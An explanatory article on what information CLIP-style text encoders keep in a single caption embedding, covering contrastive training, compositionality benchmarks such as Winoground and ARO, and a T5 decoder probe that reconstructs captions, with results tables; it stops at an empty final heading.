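# Reconstructing Captions from the Text Embeddings of Contrastive Vision-Language Models

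## Contrastive vision-language models and the single caption vector

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn a picture and its caption into two lists of numbers a computer can compare. The best-known example is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. People use such models to search photographs by description and to sort pictures into categories without training a classifier for them. Image generators such as DALL-E 2 also build on them.

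In all of these uses, one half of the model, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a single vector called the caption embedding. This vector is a list of 512 or 768 numbers in the versions of CLIP relevant here. Whatever the model later does with the caption depends on what information the vector keeps. One way to find out is to train another network to reconstruct the caption from the vector alone, as Kamath, Hessel and Chang did in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023).

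### Two encoders and one score

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The model scales both vectors to length 1 and takes their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The model has no layer that processes the caption's words together with regions of the image, so a fact about the caption can affect the match only through this dot product.

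Training uses batches of N image-caption pairs. The model scores every image against every caption, which gives N² scores, of which N belong to true pairs. Training then lowers this loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
$$

Here s with subscripts i and j is the cosine between image i and caption j, so s with subscripts i and i is the score of a true pair. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i among all N captions, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i among all N images. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply differences in cosine affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues learned τ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped 1/τ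 at 100. At that limit, a lead of 0.01 in cosine multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a lead of 0.05 by almost 150, so small differences in cosine can decide a match.

### From caption to vector

To encode the caption "an orange cat and a brown dog", the software first lowercases it and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. It then adds a start marker and an end marker. Each token becomes a vector that also carries the token's position, and the sequence passes through a transformer, which has 12 layers in the base model.

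The transformer is causal: at each layer a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. At "orange" the network has no access to "cat". At "cat" it can combine the two, but "dog" is still out of reach. Only the end-of-text marker, in last place, can draw on the whole caption. CLIP takes the top-layer state at that marker, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned matrix. The result has 512 numbers in the model called ViT-B/32 and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14. The states at all the other tokens play no part in the score. (The causal design had nothing to do with matching. Radford and colleagues chose it to keep open the option of starting from a pretrained language model.)

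This architecture does not force the model to discard word order. "An orange cat and a brown dog" and "a brown cat and an orange dog" are different input sequences and will almost surely produce different vectors. Training determines whether those vectors differ in a consistent way that reflects which colour belongs to which animal, a matter researchers call binding, and whether a dot product with an image vector can make use of the difference.

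### Why systems use one vector

The alternative to separate encoders is a network that processes the image and caption together. It can compare them in more detail, but it has to run again for every pair. With separate encoders, an operator can embed a billion images once and store the vectors. Each new query then requires one pass through the text encoder and a nearest-neighbour search. Kamath and colleagues mention this use and steering image generators, as well as the large batches that contrastive training needs.

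Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Two separate encoders can score every image-caption combination in such a batch with 65,536 passes and one matrix multiplication, whereas a joint network would need over a billion passes.

CLIP's designers first trained a system to predict an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained. Training the baseline to match captions with images instead made it another four times as efficient. Radford and colleagues attribute the first system's slowness to the variety of texts that can accompany one image, so they chose the easier task of predicting which whole text goes with which image. CLIP is therefore never trained to reproduce the exact words of a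 caption.

### Why matching may not reward word order

The loss penalizes a caption embedding only for being too close to the wrong images in its batch, or an image embedding for being too close to the wrong captions. Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a horse eating grass, and the other captions are about kitchens, football and wedding cakes. The words "horse", "grass" and "eating" identify the right caption in any order, so encoding who eats whom would reduce the loss by almost nothing. It would reduce the loss more if the batch also contained "the grass is eating the horse", but *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that training batches rarely contain such near-misses.

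This explanation comes from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. To test it, they shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and had CLIP pick the right caption for each of 5,000 test images. Its first choice was right for 50.3% of images with intact captions and 34.1% with shuffled ones. They describe most models' losses as marginal, but that understates the loss for CLIP, whose accuracy fell by about a third. Some of that drop may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the missing word order. Still, CLIP picked the right shuffled caption out of thousands for about a third of the images, so it can match many images to their captions by vocabulary alone.

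*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) finds that in contrastive text encoders, the embedding of a phrase that names two things lies close to the sum of the two words' embeddings, nearly as close as in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The sum is the same in either word order, but the difference between the phrase's embedding and the sum, though limited in size, could still encode the order.

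### Winoground and ARO

Two benchmarks brought the problem to wide attention. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 handmade examples, each with two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption places a tree in a shopping cart, and the other places the cart in the tree. The text score is the share of examples in which a model picks the right caption for both images. The image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score is the share in which it does both.

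None of the models in the original study beat chance on the image or group score. Dual encoders have improved little since. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) tested five versions of CLIP and of SigLIP, a later model of the same type. All had group scores between 7% and 13%.

| Scorer | Text score | Image score | Group score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 | Thrush and colleagues |
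| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 | Thrush and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 | Thrush and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.25 | 10.50 | 7.25 | Anudeep and Poddar |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 37.25 | 16.50 | 12.25 | Anudeep and Poddar |

Image scores can fall below chance because when one of the two photographs lies closer to the content that both captions share, both captions select that photograph and the example fails. Anudeep and Poddar found that in 60% of the image failures of CLIP ViT-B/32, the two correct pairs together still scored higher than the two swapped pairs. The text score avoids this problem because it compares two captions against the same image. It is the better guide to whether the caption embeddings differ in a useful way, and CLIP's text score is only a few points above chance.

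Not all AI models have this weakness. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a group score of 69.75 for GPT-4.1, a language model that also takes images and does not have to compress the caption into one vector for a dot product. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 13.25 for SigLIP 2-Giant, one of the larger dual encoders.

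Winoground is small, and some of its examples require common sense or knowledge of idioms as well as attention to word order. The ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order) of Yuksekgonul and colleagues is narrower and has more than 50,000 cases. Given one image, the model chooses between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", or between two captions with the adjectives swapped. CLIP chose correctly in 59% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribute cases, where guessing gives 50%. In another task, CLIP had to pick the original caption from a set that also included four reordered versions. It was correct for 46% of the captions from COCO and 59% of those from Flickr30k, a similar collection, where guessing gives 20%.

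Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this bag-of-words behaviour, meaning that the model tends to treat a caption as an unordered set of words. Word order still has some effect on CLIP's scores, since a strict bag-of-words model would give all five orderings the same score and stay at 20%.

ARO's wrong captions are often implausible, so a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without looking at any picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models with no access to the image outperformed leading vision-language models on benchmarks of this kind. A high score on ARO is therefore weak evidence of visual understanding. CLIP's low score is harder to dismiss, because CLIP did poorly even though it could have rejected many of the wrong captions from the text alone.

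The best support for the incentive explanation comes from an intervention by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO, adding to each batch copies of the captions with two nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped, along with similar-looking images. The loss penalized the model for matching an image to a swapped caption. The resulting model, NegCLIP, reached 81% on the relation cases and 86% on finding the original COCO caption. Fine-tuning on the same data without these additions gave 63% and 36%. The swapped training captions resemble the wrong answers in the test, so the gain may not carry over fully to other material. Still, it suggests that a vector of 512 numbers can hold more information about word order than CLIP's original training put there.

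### Probing an embedding directly

A wrong match may occur because the caption embedding lacks the necessary information, because the image embedding lacks it, or because both hold it in forms that their dot product doesn't capture. For example, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh found in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that simple classifiers could read binding from CLIP's caption embeddings, even though CLIP chose between captions with close to chance accuracy. To learn about the text encoder, one therefore has to examine its output without any image.

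The usual tool is a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier trained to predict some linguistic property from a model's internal representations. The model stays frozen, so the classifier can use only information the representations already contain. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built ten such tasks for sentence embeddings, each with 100,000 training sentences. One task is to predict the tense of the main verb. Another, called bigram shift, is to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped.

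The baseline averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence, which discards word order. It did no better than guessing on bigram shift, as expected. It did well on tense because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. A classifier can therefore succeed at a task without the information that the task's name suggests.

A classification probe also tests only the property its designer chose. A probe that generates the whole sentence doesn't require that choice. To write "an orange cat and a brown dog" from the embedding, it must get the animals, the colours, their pairing and the order right together. The result is harder to interpret, though, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence wrong and the probe's own model of English also affects the output.

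The network that does the writing is an autoregressive decoder, which produces text one token at a time. If z is the embedding and the caption x consists of tokens x₁ to x_T, the decoder computes

$$
p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, z)
$$

At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the embedding and the tokens already written. After "an orange", "cat" may be the most likely token, and after "an orange cat", the caption could continue with "and" or stop. Without z, the formula describes an ordinary language model. Kamath and colleagues took their decoder from T5, a pretrained model introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that it was trained to fill in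 groups of words removed from web pages, so it has already learned the patterns of English sentences before it receives a caption embedding.

Kamath and colleagues compared five existing text encoders:

- CLIP ViT-B/32, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, gives 512 numbers per caption. The name describes its image encoder, a Vision Transformer that cuts pictures into patches 32 pixels wide.
- CLIP ViT-L/14 has a larger image encoder and a wider text encoder, also with 12 layers, that gives 768 numbers.
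- NegCLIP is ViT-B/32 after the fine-tuning with swapped captions, and gives 512 numbers.
- RoBERTa-CLIP, also with 512 numbers, pairs a ViT-B/32 image encoder with a text encoder that started out as RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text alone.
- Sentence-BERT, from Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, is a text-only model that learned to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. The version in the comparison gives 768 numbers, and its training data included COCO captions but no images.

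## Training a decoder to reconstruct the caption

Kamath and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each of these five encoders and counted how many captions each decoder reproduced word for word. The method derives directly from earlier research on text-only models.

### Vec2Sent

Kerscher and Eger (2020), in *Vec2Sent*, wanted to examine sentence embeddings without deciding in advance which linguistic properties to test for. They froze nine sentence encoders and, for each, trained a recurrent decoder, a network that writes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has written. At each step, the decoder received the previous word's vector concatenated with the sentence embedding. They trained the decoders on 1.4 million news sentences of at most 15 tokens and tested them on 10,000 sentences from the following year's news.

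The researchers counted both exact matches and outputs that contained all the right words in any order. Comparing the two counts shows whether an encoder loses words or their order. An average of word vectors, which ignores order, had the best any-order score of the nine encoders. But one of its reconstructions changed "I'm not sure" to "I'm sure" and rearranged the rest of the sentence.

Dividing exact matches by any-order matches gives the share of outputs with all the right words that also have them in the right order. Across the encoders, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with performance on 14 standard tasks, compared with 0.59 for exact match alone. Sentence-BERT ranked first on the standard tasks but seventh of nine on exact reconstruction, because its decoder tended to produce a sentence with a related meaning in different words. Vector length may also have affected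 the results, since the top two encoders on exact match had 4,096 and 4,800 numbers per sentence, far more than the others.

Kerscher and Eger checked whether the ranking depended on their decoder by replacing it with a simpler recurrent network that received the embedding only at the start. The exact-match rankings from the two decoders had a correlation of 0.90. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the decoder, although both decoders were recurrent networks and neither started from a large pretrained model.

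### The procedure

Kamath and colleagues used captions in place of news sentences and T5-large, a version of T5 with about 770 million parameters, in place of the recurrent decoder. For each text encoder, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the captions of Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of about three million web images with short descriptions, and leave out the images. Use 90% of the captions for training and 10% for validation.
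2. Run each caption through the frozen text encoder to get its caption embedding.
3. Pass the embedding through a new linear layer and then layer normalization, and condition T5-large on the result.
4. Train the decoder to predict each token of the caption, using the Adafactor optimizer, batches of 512 captions and 4 epochs (passes through the training data).
5. Keep the version with the lowest loss on the validation captions.
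6. Generate the test captions with a beam size of 5 and count exact matches.

Training requires little computation by current standards. A frozen encoder always gives the same vector for the same caption, so each caption needs to be encoded only once. Three million vectors of 512 numbers take up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Over four epochs, the decoder is updated a little over 20,000 times.

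The linear layer is necessary because the vectors differ in length. T5-large works internally with vectors of 1,024 numbers, while CLIP ViT-B/32 supplies 512. Layer normalization then brings the values to a standard scale, by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned adjustment to each. If z is the caption embedding, the decoder receives

$$
h = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(Wz + b)
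$$

where the matrix W and the vector b are learned. For a batch of N captions, with x subscript i,t standing for token t of caption i, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta, W, b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,t-1},\,h_i\right)
$$

Here θ stands for the decoder's weights. Training adjusts θ and the new layers but never the text encoder. (Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, do the reverse: they freeze T5 and use a similar loss to improve CLIP's text encoder.)

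Anyone repeating the experiment has to settle a few details. Kamath and colleagues give no learning rate, though Adafactor can set its own step size, and they don't specify how T5 takes in the vector. They announced a code release, but the first author's GitHub profile lists the repository as "Coming soon!"

The simplest design would put h where T5's decoder normally receives the output of T5's encoder. That output usually has one vector per input token, and at each step the decoder computes a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that add up to 1. With only one vector, the weight is always 1, so each decoder layer adds the same contribution from the caption embedding at every step, much as Vec2Sent's decoder received the same embedding with every word. Only the text written so far changes between steps, and the decoder has to use it to determine which part of the embedding matters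 next. Another design would first send h through T5's encoder. The encoder's 24 layers might make more of the vector decodable, so replications that use different designs could get somewhat different scores.

A smaller ambiguity is which CLIP vector to use, because the published vector sizes fit the end-of-text state both before and after CLIP's final matrix. The choice probably matters little, because the matrix is square in both models and the probe's linear layer can compensate for it unless it almost erases some directions. For a study of matching, the vector after the matrix is the natural choice, since CLIP compares that one with images.

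### One caption from training to test

Suppose for simplicity that each word in the caption "an orange cat and a brown dog" is one token. Suppose also that the caption's embedding has kept all the words and the order of the colours, but has lost which animal goes with which colour.

In training, the decoder receives h and a start symbol and assigns a probability to every possible first token. Regardless of what it predicted, it then receives the correct first word, "an", and assigns probabilities for the second. "Orange" is nearly certain, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. After "an orange", the best the decoder can do is give "cat" and "dog" a probability of about 0.5 each, so the correct word adds −log 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. Once the decoder receives "cat", only one animal is left, so the rest of the caption is easy to predict.

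The loss for the whole caption is therefore about 0.69, or less than 0.09 per token if the end marker is counted. That is very low for a language model, yet the decoder would get the caption right only half the time. Two encoders can thus differ slightly in loss but greatly in exact match if the uncertainty is about a word that decides the meaning.

At test time the decoder predicts each token from the tokens it has already generated. Beam search with a beam size of 5 extends the five most probable partial captions with every possible next token, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats. Both "an orange cat" and "an orange dog" would stay among the five and be extended into complete sentences. The search then returns the sentence with the highest total probability. If that is "an orange dog and a brown cat" by a small margin, the result is fluent and contains every animal and colour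 from the original, but scores zero. A wider beam wouldn't help, because the correct caption was already among the candidates and had a lower probability.

### Testing without images

Every Winoground example needed an image to fit each of its two captions. This requirement limits what a benchmark can contain, because some captions are easy to write but hard to find photographs for, such as "a giraffe pouring tea for a lobster" and "a lobster pouring tea for a giraffe."

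A recovery probe needs only captions, because CLIP's text encoder doesn't take images as input. A researcher can change "two cats" to "five cats" or "no cats" and see which versions the decoder can reconstruct, without having to find pictures that differ only in the number of cats. Kamath and colleagues used this approach to build CompPrompts, a set of test captions that range from a single object to several interacting objects. The probe can also test captions for scenes that nobody has photographed, which is useful because people often ask image generators for such scenes.

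Because the test uses no images, it can also include Sentence-BERT, which an image-matching test could not evaluate. A weak image encoder cannot be the reason a reconstruction fails.

The decoder has less of this freedom because it learns from captions of real web pictures. A caption about lobsters pouring tea is unusual for both the text encoder and the decoder, so either could cause a failure to reconstruct it.

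### The T5 autoencoder control

A low exact-match score would be weak evidence about CLIP if the task were impossible for any encoder. One vector might not be able to hold a whole caption, or T5 might not be able to learn to turn a vector into a sentence from three million examples. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a positive control, a case in which recovery should succeed if the method works.

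The control is a T5 autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a caption into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder must reconstruct the caption from it. Because the vector comes from T5, it may already be arranged in a way that suits T5's decoder, which would give it an unfair advantage. Kamath and colleagues therefore shuffled its dimensions. The shuffle has to be the same for every caption, or the decoder would have no stable pattern to learn.

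This control reached 92.9% exact match, and its mistakes were typically minor. A single vector can therefore hold nearly all the detail in captions of this kind, and T5 can learn to decode it. When CLIP's text encoders score lower, the single-vector format alone does not explain the gap.

The control does not establish that T5 can decode every encoder's vectors equally well. Shuffling is a mild disguise, because a linear layer can undo it completely. If P is the matrix that shuffles the vector and W is a linear layer that works on the original order, then

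$$
(WP^{-1})(Pz) = Wz
$$

so the layer WP⁻¹ works just as well on the shuffled vector. The probe has a linear layer in exactly the right place to learn this. CLIP's vectors may hold some information in a form that no linear layer can convert into what T5 needs, and then the decoder's later layers have to do the conversion. The control provides no test of how well they do it.

The control has two other advantages over CLIP. Its vector is twice as long as that of ViT-B/32 and a third longer than that of ViT-L/14, and an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas CLIP is trained only to match captions with images. The experiment is partly meant to measure the effect of this difference in training. The difference in length is a confound, and an autoencoder with a vector of 512 numbers would have been a closer comparison for ViT-B/32.

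Kamath and colleagues report that even the control failed on a caption about a penguin on Mars, so its high average doesn't guarantee that the probe can recover every caption a person might invent. A vector of 1,024 numbers can in principle easily hold a single sentence, so the control more likely failed because few captions in the training data resemble this one. If so, CLIP's failure on a similarly strange caption would be weak evidence that its text encoder had lost the content.

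### How much text one vector can hold

In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) tested how much text a vector could hold if it were chosen as well as possible. They trained a recurrent language model on 50 million news sentences and froze it. For each of 100 other sentences, they then searched for a vector that would make the model produce that sentence when added to its internal state at every step. The search maximized the same log-probability that appears in the recovery probe's loss, but the probe keeps the vector fixed and trains the decoder instead.

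With 4,096 numbers, their largest model reached 99.0% exact match, and with 512 it reached 51.5%. Their formula for exact match counts the positions at which the words agree, but the reported values fit a count of whole sentences better. Results were worse for longer sentences. Recovery of random token sequences dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens, so the model relied partly on its knowledge of English to reconstruct sentences.

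Later language models can reconstruct much longer texts from one vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues ran a similar search with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025). A single vector was enough for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, with at least 99% of the tokens correct when the model received the correct preceding text at each step. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. They found that the limit depends on how unpredictable the text is for the model rather than on its length. Mezentsev and Oseledets got hundreds of accurate tokens from two learned vectors in a single pass, and found that many different vectors can produce the same text (*Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, 2025).

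Kuratov and colleagues also give a simple upper bound. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

$$
L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}
$$

tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|, if all tokens are equally likely. For CLIP ViT-B/32, with 512 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of about 49,000, the bound is about 525 tokens. CLIP accepts at most 77. The raw size of the vector is therefore no obstacle, although this calculation assumes that every bit is usable, which no trained encoder comes near.

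These searches show only that suitable vectors exist. They start from the finished sentence and tailor a vector to it, sometimes over thousands of steps. (*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies a search to CLIP in the other direction, looking for a text whose embedding matches a given one.) An encoder has a much harder task, because it must produce a good vector for a new sentence in one pass, using a rule that works for all sentences. When Subramani and colleagues replaced their search method with Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, recovery fell to at most 1 point out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. According to Kuratov and colleagues, methods that use an encoder typically compress no more than about 10 tokens into each vector without loss, compared with about 1,500 for vectors tailored to one text.

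## Which captions are recovered and which are not

In results published by Kamath and colleagues in 2023, the T5 autoencoder control reconstructed 92.9% of the test captions. Sentence-BERT, the best of the five encoders, averaged 41.6% exact match, and CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 13.2%. The failures were concentrated in captions about how things relate to each other, how many there are, or what is absent.

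### CompPrompts

The test set, CompPrompts, contains 18,100 captions that describe one or two objects with up to two attributes, and some include a count or a negation. The captions grow more complex from type to type, so comparing the types shows which additions an encoder handles badly. The table gives a made-up caption for each type and an error that would make the reconstruction count as wrong. The last column marks the types that Kamath and colleagues list among the weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder.

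| Caption type | Illustrative caption | Error that scores zero | Listed weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | a cat | a dog | No |
| Object with adjective | an orange cat | a brown cat | No |
| Spatial relation | a cat to the left of a dog | a dog to the left of a cat | Yes |
| Transitive verb | a cat chasing a dog | a dog chasing a cat | Yes |
| Two bound adjectives | an orange cat and a brown dog | a brown cat and an orange dog | Yes |
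| Count | five cats | three cats | Yes |
| Negation | a table with no cats | a table with cats | Yes |

In the relation, verb and two-adjective rows, the incorrect reconstruction has the same words as the original caption in a different order. In the count and negation rows, it differs by one short word. All of these errors are fluent English but describe a different scene from the original.

Kamath and colleagues paired the nouns at random, whereas in ordinary captions one word often makes another easy to predict. A decoder that has written "a man riding a" can continue with "horse" or "bicycle" almost without help from the embedding. If the embedding indicates only that the caption contains "man", "horse" and "riding", the decoder will put "man" first and nearly always be right. That success would come from T5's training on English text and would show little about CLIP.

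"A crab pushing a goat" and "a goat pushing a crab" are about equally unlikely, so the decoder has to get the order from the vector. Random pairing doesn't remove every clue, since a verb such as "eating" favours an animal as its subject whatever the other noun is. Random pairing also makes the captions stranger than the ones people usually write, which may lower every encoder's scores.

### How the five encoders compare

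| Text encoder | Average exact match (%) | Numbers per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 41.6 | 768 |
| RoBERTa-CLIP | 28.9 | 512 |
| NegCLIP | 28.6 | 512 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.5 | 768 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 13.2 | 512 |

The three scores near 28.5% are effectively a tie. With 18,100 captions, the sampling error is about a third of a percentage point, and retraining the decoders could shift the scores further. But the three encoders have different strengths.

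ViT-L/14 recovers more than twice as many captions as ViT-B/32. OpenAI trained both on the same data, so the gain comes from the larger model and perhaps from the longer vector. But vector length can't be the main limit on recovery, because NegCLIP and RoBERTa-CLIP match ViT-L/14 with 512 numbers instead of 768, and Sentence-BERT beats it by 13 points with a vector of the same length.

The larger model was better on most caption types but not on spatial relations. A later experiment with a different kind of probe also found no benefit from size on spatial relations. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) generated captions from annotated photographs. Most captions had five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table." They trained a linear classifier to name the spatial relation from the text encoder's end-of-text state, then changed one relation word in new captions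 and checked whether the classifier named the new relation. Guessing among the 16 relations would be right 6% of the time. The classifier was right about 13% of the time for ViT-B/32, 12% for ViT-L/14 and 11% for a version of ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on larger images. A classifier given only word counts reached 42%.

Those captions are much longer than the ones in CompPrompts. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, the classifier named the new relation in about 55% of cases from ViT-B/32, while word counts gave a perfect score. For colours the two were nearly equal, at 85% and 87%. CLIP's vector therefore loses a good deal about the relation word itself, even before the question of which object stands where. The word does reach the network: a classifier reading the state at the relation word's own position was almost always right. The loss occurs on the way to the end-of-text marker.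 (The comparison between sizes is less telling than it looks, because the larger encoders barely improved on colours either.)

The cleanest comparison is between NegCLIP and ViT-B/32, which differ only in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning more than doubled exact match, but the gain could come from the swapped captions it added, the ordinary COCO captions it included, or both. COCO captions describe scenes plainly, so they are probably closer to CompPrompts than most web text is. None of the other four encoders separates these effects, but an encoder fine-tuned on COCO without the swapped captions would have.

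RoBERTa-CLIP did better than CLIP on negation, which suggests that pretraining on text helps. This makes sense because web captions mostly describe what a picture contains, and a word like "no" does little to distinguish one picture from another. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words in ordinary prose, where "no" and "not" strongly affect what can follow. But pretraining isn't the only difference between the two models. RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, while CLIP's text transformer is causal. RoBERTa-CLIP also learned from different image-text pairs, because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data.

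Sentence-BERT ranks first here, which is perhaps the least favorable result for the encoders trained with images, although it was among the weaker encoders on exact reconstruction in Vec2Sent. Its training data included COCO captions, which may have helped, but NegCLIP was also trained on them and still scored 13 points lower.

### Right words in the wrong order

Like Kerscher and Eger, Kamath and colleagues distinguished missing words from wrong word order. Among outputs that contained all the right words, the order was wrong in 51.8% of cases for CLIP ViT-B/32, 55.5% for ViT-L/14, 37.2% for NegCLIP and 62.8% for RoBERTa-CLIP.

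To interpret these figures, one needs to know how a decoder would do without any information about order. Take a caption with two nouns, such as "a crab pushing a goat". Suppose the decoder knows all the words and puts the crab first with probability q, whatever the true order. If both orders are equally common in the test set, its error rate is

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)+\tfrac{1}{2}q=\tfrac{1}{2}
$$

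Random pairing also keeps a decoder's tendency to put crabs before goats from changing the result, because the tendency helps on half the captions and hurts on the other half. ViT-B/32's 51.8% is therefore about what one would expect if its vector gave the decoder no information about the order of two nouns.

How can an encoder do worse than guessing? The simplest explanation is that some captions allow more than two arrangements. In "an orange cat and a brown dog", the decoder can swap the colours, the animals or both, which gives four fluent captions. Only one of them is an exact match, so guessing fails 75% of the time. (Swapping both gives "a brown dog and an orange cat", which means the same as the original but still counts as an error.) If a share s of the captions have four arrangements and the rest have two, the error rate from guessing is

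$$
0.5+0.25s
$$

With about half the captions of each kind, this gives 62.5%, almost exactly RoBERTa-CLIP's figure. ViT-L/14's 55.5% would need only about a fifth of the captions to have four arrangements. The mix can differ between encoders tested on the same captions because the analysis includes a caption only if the decoder got all its words right. If an encoder preserves words well, the analysis includes more of its long captions, which can be misordered in more ways. RoBERTa-CLIP's figure is therefore compatible with it encoding at least as much about word order as ViT-B/32, and the ranking of the three encoders above 50% probably doesn't mean much.

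NegCLIP's error rate of 37.2%, by contrast, is too low to come from guessing between two or four arrangements, which would be wrong at least half the time. Its vectors must therefore carry some information about order that the decoder can use, though the amount is modest. If every caption had two possible arrangements, a decoder that recovered the order of about a quarter of the captions and guessed for the rest would have the same error rate.

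The swapped captions are the likely cause. Fine-tuning CLIP on COCO without them made it worse at picking the original COCO caption from reordered versions in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test, so exposure to cleaner captions doesn't seem to teach a model about order. RoBERTa-CLIP also supports this explanation. RoBERTa's pretraining strongly encouraged it to track word order, and its attention lets "orange" draw on "cat" as well as the reverse, yet little information about order seems to reach the decoder after contrastive training with images. CLIP's causal design is therefore unlikely to be the main reason word order is lost.

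Garg and Shani also tested order without a decoder. They took 1,280 single-sentence captions, swapped the two objects in each, and trained a linear classifier on the end-of-text state of ViT-B/32 to tell the originals from the swapped versions. It classified 57.4% of new captions correctly, against 50% for guessing. They interpret this as a weak trace of order, and note that it may partly reflect plausibility, since "cup on table" is more usual than "table on cup".

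The test has a second problem, which biases the result in the opposite direction. No general feature of word order distinguishes original sentences from swapped ones, so the classifier has to know something about cats and mats to label "the mat is on the cat" as swapped. It could do badly even if the vector recorded perfectly which object is on which. The 57.4% is consistent with the reconstruction results but adds little to them.

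### What the errors look like

Reconstructions from *Robustness in Both Domains* illustrate these errors, although they come from a search rather than a trained decoder. The researchers sampled 100 COCO captions and embedded each one. For each caption, they started from random tokens and adjusted them step by step until the text's embedding was as close as possible to the caption's. Two of the encoders, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, are larger than any CLIP version in the 2023 comparison.

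The search on ViT-g/14 reconstructed "A clean kitchen with the windows white and open" as "view of a white kitchen and nicely clean windows", which swaps "clean" and "white" and omits "open". For a caption about a car and a public transit vehicle, the text from ViT-H/14 began "public transit car alongside a vehicle". A striped plane against the sun became a plane with "sunlight stripes". Counts were recovered better in these samples, with the correct numbers for two women, two cars and four computers.

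| Encoder | Cosine similarity reached | Original words recovered (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.89 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.86 | 33.5 | 8.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 0.94 | 43.7 | 5.6 |

The word count ignores order, while BLEU rewards matching sequences of words. ViT-g/14 has the highest share of recovered words and the lowest BLEU. *Robustness in Both Domains* suggests that the low BLEU scores could come from the bag-of-words behaviour of CLIP models.

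The original caption would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target, but the search stopped at 0.86 to 0.94, so it missed a text that the encoder places closer to the target. Some of the lost word order is therefore due to the search. The search also has no model of English to keep its output grammatical, and much of what it returns is nonsense. When the researchers repeated the search on encoders they had fine-tuned to resist small spelling changes, it recovered 46% to 55% of the words and BLEU rose to between 12 and 14, but the word order was still poor.

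### Newer encoders

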